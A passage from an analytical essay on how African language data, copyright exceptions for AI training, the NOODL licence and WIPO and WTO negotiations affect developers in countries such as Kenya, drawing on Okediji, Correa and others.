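Masakhane and others then collected their own data, often by recording speakers. This is expensive, and Omino says many funders require grantees to release the results under Creative Commons Zero (CC0), which gives up all rights. Any company can then use the recordings, and the one with the most computing power will probably build a product first and sell it to African governments. This resembles the pattern Okediji described in 2016, except that a charity rather than taxpayers paid for the data.

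Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, illustrate the problem with a story based on conversations with developers. Four African researchers release data on twenty languages under CC0, and a large technology company turns it into a translation tool that local schools can't afford. This isn't a documented case, and Okorie and Omino don't estimate how often such things happen. Masakhane's own outputs mostly carry a licence that requires credit but, like CC0, lets anyone use them commercially.

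The two lawyers' solution is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which they developed with others in 2024. The Igbo name refers to building up the community. They borrow their reasoning from a 2022 ruling in which South Africa's Constitutional Court held that copyright law must take account of the greater hardship it causes people with visual disabilities. The same terms can be unfair to people in unequal positions, so NOODL's terms vary by user. Omino's talk and the article describe those terms differently.

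| User | Terms in Omino's talk | Terms in Okorie and Omino's article |
|---|---|---|
| African developer | CC0, so no conditions | Must share adaptations under NOODL; may use the data commercially only outside Africa and other developing countries |
| Developer in another developing country, such as Brazil | A Creative Commons licence | Same as for African developers |
| Large technology company from a rich country | Must negotiate with the developers who collected the data, and the community must benefit | Must share adaptations under NOODL and give the community a benefit, such as money, computing access or a joint project |

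The Nairobi start-up could train its farming assistant on NOODL data and sell the assistant to Kenyan farmers under the terms in the talk, but not under those in the article, because Kenya is a developing country. The article's rule presumably protects communities from paying for their own data, but it would also block the local business that the licence is meant to help.

Tiers based on geography can also lead to disputes over who belongs in which tier. A San Francisco laboratory could open a subsidiary in Nairobi to qualify for the cheaper terms. A large Chinese AI company might also claim them, since China has long called itself a developing country.

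Okediji's fear of silos applies here as well. One Masakhane dataset, which includes Ugandan languages, has a Creative Commons licence that requires anyone who adapts the data to use the same licence. NOODL similarly requires adaptations to use NOODL. If merging this dataset with one under NOODL counts as adapting them, no developer can do it without breaking one of the licences, even though both datasets come from people who want to help African languages.

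### The case against owning data

Some of the strongest arguments against property in data come from the global South. Carlos Correa directs the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. In *Data in Legal Limbo*, Correa (2020) explains that copyright protects at most an original selection or arrangement of data, and gives several reasons not to create a new ownership right to cover the rest.

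If data were property, it would be hard to say where one owner's data ends, since firms copy and reprocess data constantly. If people had to consent to every use of their personal data, they would have little time for anything else. Somebody might own facts such as the current temperature. Patents expire, but a drug company could own its clinical trial results forever and keep makers of cheap generic medicines from relying on them. It is also unclear whether the owner should be the person the data describes or the company that collected it.

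The European Union's experience supports Correa. The EU has given databases special protection since 1996, and he cites the European Commission's own finding that this right had "no proven impact" on how many databases Europe produces. The Commission later proposed an exclusive right for producers of machine data, but the EU dropped the idea. Its 2023 Data Act instead gives users of connected devices access to the data those devices generate.

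Okediji's best reply is that her argument doesn't require anyone to own facts. In her 2016 essay, she accepts that facts are free and asks for conditions on what firms build with them. In a 2019 article that Jotwell reviewed, she also explored an analogy between traditional knowledge and trade secrets. A trade secret gives its holder a claim against someone who obtains it improperly, but not against someone who discovers it independently. Correa himself points out that TRIPS doesn't use the word "owners" for secret information and refers instead to information "lawfully within their control". A village could therefore have a claim against a company that tricked its healers, without anybody owning the chemistry of a plant.

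This reply works for knowledge that is still secret. It does much less for recordings a community has already put online, which are the ones AI developers can collect most easily. Correa also warns that leaving data without any rights may strengthen the largest digital companies' control of data markets, which is close to Okediji's own worry about free release.

### Is intellectual property the wrong tool?

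A broader criticism is that no form of intellectual property can solve these problems. Carys Craig, a Canadian copyright scholar whom Okorie and Omino cite, warns of a "copyright trap", the mistaken belief that copyright is the best way to protect human creators from AI. Copyright rewards whoever owns a large catalogue, and in the JW300 case that was a religious organisation in the United States. In the recording projects, as Omino explains, the law gives copyright to the person who makes the recording, so the speaker may get nothing. Stronger copyright also wouldn't add missing languages to training sets.

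NOODL has this weakness because a licence matters only if the user would otherwise need permission. If a court treats training as fair use, a US laboratory that finds a copy of the dataset elsewhere may be able to ignore the terms. Okorie and Omino argue that a data licence can also rest on contract, confidentiality or data protection law. But contract and confidentiality generally bind only people who have accepted terms or know that the material is confidential.

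Okediji agrees with much of this criticism. She concludes in her study of Australian law that the common law is ultimately inadequate for traditional knowledge, and in the Leppert conversation she asked for new privacy law as well as new ideas about property. She says the 2024 WIPO treaty on genetic resources stops short of creating substantive rights in traditional knowledge. Her strongest answer, in the 2016 essay, is that even if a community or a government claims no rights, the default rules still give rights to the company that builds the product. Australian claimants did get some protection from imperfect laws while they waited for better ones.

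That is a good reason for communities to bargain with their existing rights, but a weak reason to create new exclusive rights in data. For African language data, the easiest place to start may be the grant agreement, which can be changed without a new statute. A funder that now requires CC0 could instead let local developers use a new dataset for two years before releasing it to everyone else, or pay for computing time along with the recordings.

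## What developing countries should seek in international negotiations

A government that wants different copyright rules has to work within treaties it has already signed. In the 2018 paper, Okediji proposes three changes. Copyright should become a set of rules on unfair conduct and competition. The global system should deliberately let countries' rules differ, which she calls progressive disharmonisation. And the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, should help write copyright norms alongside WIPO. She calls these ideas "some initial steps" and drafts no clauses for them, so a government would have to draft the proposals itself.

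### Rules on conduct

Okediji wants copyright to regulate unfair conduct, leave room for national economic planning and open the global market "on competitive, rather than monopolistic, terms". She wants policymakers to stop treating it as a code of authors' rights or a way to support a professional creative class.

Taken literally, this would violate the Berne Convention, whose exclusive rights apply whether or not a user has behaved unfairly. Changing Berne's main rules takes a unanimous vote, so France alone could block a change.

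A milder version could use the leeway TRIPS gives countries to act against abusive licensing. Kenya could void any contract term that prohibits a use its copyright exceptions allow, then propose the same rule at WIPO. The EU voided such terms in 2019 for its research exception for data mining. The rule would have helped Masakhane with JW300 only if Kenyan law had also included a data mining exception and had applied to the website's terms.

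More specific ideas came out of a February 2026 meeting at the Cradle of Humankind in South Africa, where African officials, academics, AI developers and artists discussed "Just AI". The Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Knowledge Governance and Just AI* records their proposals but doesn't claim that everyone agreed. Okediji isn't among the listed participants. Some participants wanted African developers to be free to reverse engineer the dominant models and to use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. They also wanted dominant companies to have a duty to license. These are the kind of market conduct rules Okediji has in mind, but a Kenyan regulator would struggle to enforce a duty to license against a company with no office or assets in Kenya.

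Developing countries have tried to negotiate rules of conduct before. In the 1970s they asked the UN for a code on technology transfer that would have limited restrictive licence terms, but the talks ended without agreement in 1985. Dladla (2025), in *African Approaches to Intellectual Property*, argues that Okediji uses the word "decolonisation" to renew the radical 1970s debates on the right to development, with the aim of undoing the imperialist side of international law and intellectual property. He criticises another scholar, Caroline Ncube, more sharply, arguing that she idealises the term to redeem the development enterprise.

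His reading of Okediji is closer to praise than objection. But the 2018 remedies are mild by 1970s standards, since none would have rich countries hand over technology or pay compensation. Anyone who shares Dladla's suspicion of "development" could also object that Okediji still judges copyright largely by growth and consumer welfare.

### Letting national rules differ

Okediji finds it ironic that the technology businesses now straining copyright grew up in the part of the economy that harmonised copyright rules regulated least. She concludes that the global system should enable, and even push, countries to put creativity, engagement and access first, "within the boundaries of competitive fairness". She thinks governments might scrap some bans on breaking digital locks. But putting these goals first doesn't always mean less copyright, and she also wants copyright law to have more force on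 platforms whose automatic filters override fair use.

It is unclear how much change Okediji wants. In her summary she calls for a "more radical conception of global copyright norms", but in her conclusion she refers to "small nudges in copyright doctrine".

Countries can adopt the nudges without a new treaty. TRIPS sets only minimum standards and already lets countries set their own rules on resale and machine-made works. A statement attached to the 1996 WIPO Copyright Treaty also lets members "devise new exceptions and limitations that are appropriate in the digital environment". Okediji notes that these exceptions and limitations must still pass the three-step test.

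The least developed countries have even more freedom to set their own intellectual property rules, because WTO members have exempted them from most of TRIPS until July 2034. The exemption covers Tanzania and Uganda but not Kenya. WTO members reviewed the special provisions for this group in November 2026, according to the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026). Many of these countries still belong to the Berne Convention, but it has no trade panel to enforce it.

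Differing national rules would burden small firms most. A Nairobi start-up that sells its farming assistant across East Africa would need legal advice on several sets of rules on AI training, while a US laboratory can spread that expense over a worldwide market. Koros, in *Aligning Africa’s evolving copyright landscape with Agenda 2063*, stresses that the African Continental Free Trade Area, which covers nearly the whole continent, makes harmonised standards important. Okediji's paper offers no test for how much difference is too much. One solution would be for African states to agree on a common exception that suited them better than Europe's, which would give small firms a larger market under a single rule. They could negotiate it under the free trade area's intellectual property protocol, adopted in 2023.

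Bilateral trade deals are probably the bigger threat to her proposal. Okediji calls the trade agreements of the 2010s, such as the Trans-Pacific Partnership, highly secretive and protectionist. She reports critics' objection that these deals spread strict parts of US copyright law, including criminal penalties, but left exceptions such as fair use optional. TRIPS makes each concession more burdensome because it lacks the general exemption for trade blocs that exists for tariffs. If Kenya promises Americans longer copyright in a bilateral deal, it must give the same to the nationals of every other WTO member.

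Pressure can also work without a trade deal. In 2019, after South Africa's parliament passed a copyright bill that included US-style fair use, the US government opened a review of the country's trade preferences at the request of American copyright industries. The next year South Africa's president sent the bill back to parliament, citing constitutional concerns. A government in trade talks could ask for a clause that preserves its right to create new copyright exceptions, but whether it gets one depends on how badly it needs the rest of the deal.

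### Would an exception for local languages pass the test?

Suppose Kenya wanted to use its freedom to help the Nairobi start-up. Its parliament might let anyone with lawful access to a work in Swahili, Kikuyu or another Kenyan language copy it to train an AI model, for profit or not, provided the model doesn't reproduce the work.

Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, makes an economic case for a similar approach. He argues that restrictive text and data mining rules make it illegal or too risky to digitise local archives, and that countries with such rules give up the chance to develop AI that works in their languages. Meta, which would benefit from looser rules, paid for his research. He favours the EU's opt-out model and admits that easier access to training data reduces the direct benefits to its owners.

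WTO panels have said little about how the three-step test applies to copyright. The main ruling dates from 2000 and concerned a US exception that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. The panel read "certain special cases" to mean that an exception must be clearly defined and narrow. The US exception failed partly because it covered most bars and restaurants. Kenya's exception would be clearly defined and serve one technical purpose. It is harder to say whether it is narrow, because it would cover the whole catalogue of a publisher who works only in Swahili.

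The test also requires that the exception not conflict with normal exploitation. The 2000 panel took such a conflict to mean competing with the ways owners usually earn money from a work, including ways likely to become important. Hardly anybody sells licences for Swahili training text today, but AI companies pay for some English news and books, and a Kenyan publisher could argue that the exception would prevent a Swahili market from developing. Parliament could meet this objection by suspending the exception for any collection that its owner offers to license on reasonable terms.

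Payment helps an exception pass the last step of the test, which forbids unreasonable prejudice to the owner. The records of the 1967 conference that wrote the test suggest that fair payment can make an otherwise unreasonable loss acceptable. Kenya could keep the exception free for researchers and small firms but require large companies to pay into a fund for writers. According to the Centre on Knowledge Governance, some participants at the Cradle meeting similarly thought that use should generally be free for non-profit research and might be free for commercial language tools. They thought compensation may be appropriate where an AI product competes with the works it was trained on, as in music.

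A version limited to research would very likely pass the test, and a commercial version with these safeguards probably would too. A version free for every company is more doubtful, although Japan's exception covers all languages and no government has challenged it at the WTO. A misjudgment would also be riskier for Kenya than for a large country. The United States lost the 2000 case, but it paid European music rights holders about $3.3 million to cover three years and left its statute unchanged.

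I think the design of the exception is a bigger problem than the treaty. Because it singles out Kenyan languages, it would take bargaining power from people who write in Swahili but not from Kenyans who write in English. *Intellectual property policy for Just AI in Africa*, a paper by the think tank Research ICT Africa, warns that generative AI already makes creative work precarious, especially for African artists. Okediji suggested that exclusive rights might give ordinary internet users "some leverage" against large platforms. The version of the exception with a fund fits her view best, since it keeps some of that leverage and still lets the start-up begin its work.

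### A minimum for users

Before the 2018 paper, Okediji had argued for an international instrument with a core of minimum exceptions to copyright, which looks like the opposite of disharmonisation. She and the Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz made this proposal in *Conceiving an International Instrument on Limitations and Exceptions to Copyright* (2008). Countries could add other exceptions within the limits of the three-step test. The two scholars considered non-binding forms as well as a treaty.

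The two proposals are more compatible than they seem. Existing treaties guarantee minimum protections for owners, and the 2008 instrument would add minimum protections for users, leaving countries free to set their own rules in between. Some tension remains, because every mandatory exception is a harmonised rule. If a treaty obliged all countries to allow AI training, for example, Kenya couldn't require developers to get a language community's consent. It would be safer to mandate only widely wanted exceptions, such as copying for preservation, and leave AI training to national law for now.

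The Marrakesh Treaty of 2013, which Okediji helped to negotiate for Nigeria, is a working example. It requires members to allow accessible copies of books for blind people and others who can't read ordinary print, and it lets libraries send those copies abroad. National exceptions alone often couldn't enable this sharing across borders, which is a good reason for some common rules.

African governments want more instruments of this kind. Mondaq's *Namibia now leads Africa group in negotiations for formulating norms for copyright* reported that Namibia's ambassador, speaking for the African Group at WIPO's 2025 General Assembly, called for one on libraries, archives, museums, education and research. Namibia also wanted WIPO's copyright committee to resume meeting twice a year, according to Observer24's *Namibia leads Africa group in call for IP reforms*.

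In December 2025 the African Group gave the committee a detailed draft, and the United States and the committee's chair submitted texts of their own. The committee met again in May 2026. According to WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2026), the chair will combine elements of these texts in an informal document on preservation, education, and access for people with disabilities that the Marrakesh Treaty doesn't cover. WIPO scheduled discussion of that document for a session from 30 November to 4 December 2026.

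The Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Breakthrough at SCCR48* describes the May decision as the start of the first text-based work on exceptions since 2018. "Breakthrough" seems too strong a word for an agreement to discuss an informal paper. The African draft lacks consensus, as the general counsel of STM, an association of scientific publishers, told the meeting (*2026 Interventions to Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights*). The EU still opposes a binding instrument but is willing to consider a non-binding one. Brazil would accept a joint recommendation, and the African Group is also flexible about the form.

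That flexibility makes sense because even a non-binding recommendation would give Kenyan officials something to cite when they are told they are undermining international norms. The group's coordinator, Mzukisi Qobo, complained that African countries often hear this when they seek exceptions comparable to those in the United States or the EU.

Opposition also comes from developing countries. At an event during the May session, publishers and authors from South Africa, Egypt and Brazil described how vulnerable their own industries are, according to the International Publishers Association's *SCCR 48 at WIPO*. An exception that lets a university copy a textbook published in London would also let it copy one published in Nairobi, unless the drafters limited the exception to books that aren't available locally at a fair price.

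### AI at WIPO, and the pace of negotiation

The committee handles AI training separately, under "Other Matters". According to WIPO, members asked in December 2025 for a study of how countries regulate the relationship between AI training and copyright, including payment. In May they agreed to discuss it at the next session. Brazil called the present agenda "unfit for the current times", and the Latin American and Caribbean countries want digital issues to have a permanent place on it. Several members won't agree to this until the committee has finished one of its older projects.

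Indonesia has proposed an international instrument on digital royalties, including provisions on transparency, accurate metadata and cross-border cooperation. It mainly aims to get creators paid, whereas most of Okediji's proposals concern users. Both are reasonable aims for a developing country, but they can conflict, so the Global South should not be expected to take a single position.

In November 2026 WIPO also held its first Global Forum on intellectual property and AI. *首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛聚焦治理新挑战* (Wang, 2026), a report for China's Xinhua news agency, describes it as an annual event for exchanging experience and views. Many participants agreed that intellectual property needs a new balance between incentives, competition, access and the public interest. That is close to Okediji's view in 2018, but the forum doesn't negotiate treaties.

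WIPO's slow pace is a serious objection to relying on it. Exceptions have been on the committee's agenda since 2005. Members proposed many texts between 2012 and 2018, then switched to information sessions, and the pandemic paused all of WIPO's treaty work, according to Wolters Kluwer's *WIPO SCCR Breakthroughs on Copyright L&Es and Broadcast*. The African Group tries to gain leverage by insisting that exceptions advance together with a treaty that broadcasters want. Linking the two may produce neither, because the broadcast treaty is also stalled. It has been under discussion since 1998, and the United States told the 2026 General Assembly that "much work remains" on it, according to the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *WIPO General Assembly Provides More Insight Into Way Forward on L&Es*.

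The Marrakesh Treaty took about four years from the first proposal in 2009, which shows that WIPO can move faster. But its subject was narrow, and few governments wanted to oppose its beneficiaries. AI training has neither advantage, so Kenya would do better to pass its own exception first and then use WIPO to defend it.

### What the ITU could add

Okediji asks policymakers only to consider a larger role for the ITU. She reasons that the design of online platforms now shapes what people can do with copyrighted works, and that the ITU has technical expertise that copyright negotiators may lack.

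A government could propose a cooperation agreement between WIPO and the ITU. WIPO's founding convention allows such agreements, and WIPO has had one with the WTO since 1995. The ITU could write technical standards, though it couldn't change anyone's rights under Berne or TRIPS. One standard could cover opt-outs from AI training, which Biga argues work only if owners can state them in a standard form that machines can read. A small publisher in Kampala could then mark its website once instead of learning each AI company's system.

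The standards would be voluntary unless national laws made them binding. Companies can join the ITU's technical work as paying members, so the largest AI developers might send more engineers than all the East African governments combined. Participants at the Cradle meeting proposed that African governments work through both WIPO and the ITU and include technical people in their delegations. This is sensible, but a country with one diplomat in Geneva for all intellectual property matters can't follow both agencies closely. For that country, the ITU is probably worth the effort only when it is writing a standard on opt-outs or on tracing where data came from.

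### Who gives the advice

Treaties usually come with technical assistance, which is the advice, training and funding that agencies and richer states give poorer states to help them write and run their laws. In 2018 Okediji described it as one of the "often invisible" ways harmonised rules spread. According to the *Conference Abstracts*, she argued in a 2025 keynote in Turku, Finland, that assistance was fairly benign for much of its history but has recently become a tool for getting treaties agreed. In two recent WIPO treaties it divided coalitions of countries and obscured what they were trading away. In her view, negotiators take a broad approach to assistance where it is likely to spread global norms, and a minimal one where it is likely to leave states more administrative autonomy.

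Okediji's abstract doesn't name the two treaties, but they are presumably the ones WIPO members concluded in 2024, on genetic resources and on design registration. Help with design registration makes it easier for foreign firms to get rights in a new market, while help with the genetic resources treaty could let a patent office check for itself where an invention came from. This contrast fits her argument, though two treaties are a small sample.

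The genetic resources treaty took 25 years from the first proposal, and it requires fairly little. If an invention is based on genetic resources, such as a medicinal plant, the patent applicant must disclose the country those resources came from. If it is based on associated traditional knowledge, the applicant must name the community that provided the knowledge. The treaty doesn't require the community's consent or any payment to it. A country also can't cancel a patent just because the applicant failed to disclose, unless there was fraud.

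AI training mostly falls outside these rules. A company that trained a model on recordings of village healers would not have to disclose this under the treaty unless it later sought a patent on an invention based on the healers' knowledge. Participants at the Cradle meeting wanted much more, including disclosure of any traditional knowledge used in an AI model, prior consent and a share of the benefits. The treaty's members must review it within four years of its entry into force and consider new technologies and other kinds of intellectual property. African states could use that review to propose a disclosure rule for AI training, which is easier to win than a new property right.

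Developing countries would need people who can draft it. In another of the Turku *Conference Abstracts*, Isaac Rutenberg compares two ways of giving assistance. The large patent offices prefer to advise governments directly, but their advisers tend to lack local context and give much the same advice everywhere. The other way is to support local experts, who then advise their own government. This gives the donor less control over the advice the ministry gets, which is an advantage from Okediji's point of view.

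Developing countries could therefore ask that treaty assistance fund their own universities and copyright offices. Foreign advice in favour of broad exceptions needs the same scrutiny as advice in favour of strong rights. The Centre on Knowledge Governance published its record of the Cradle meeting in a technical assistance series, and a Kenyan official should be able to judge the Centre's advice as critically as a publisher's.
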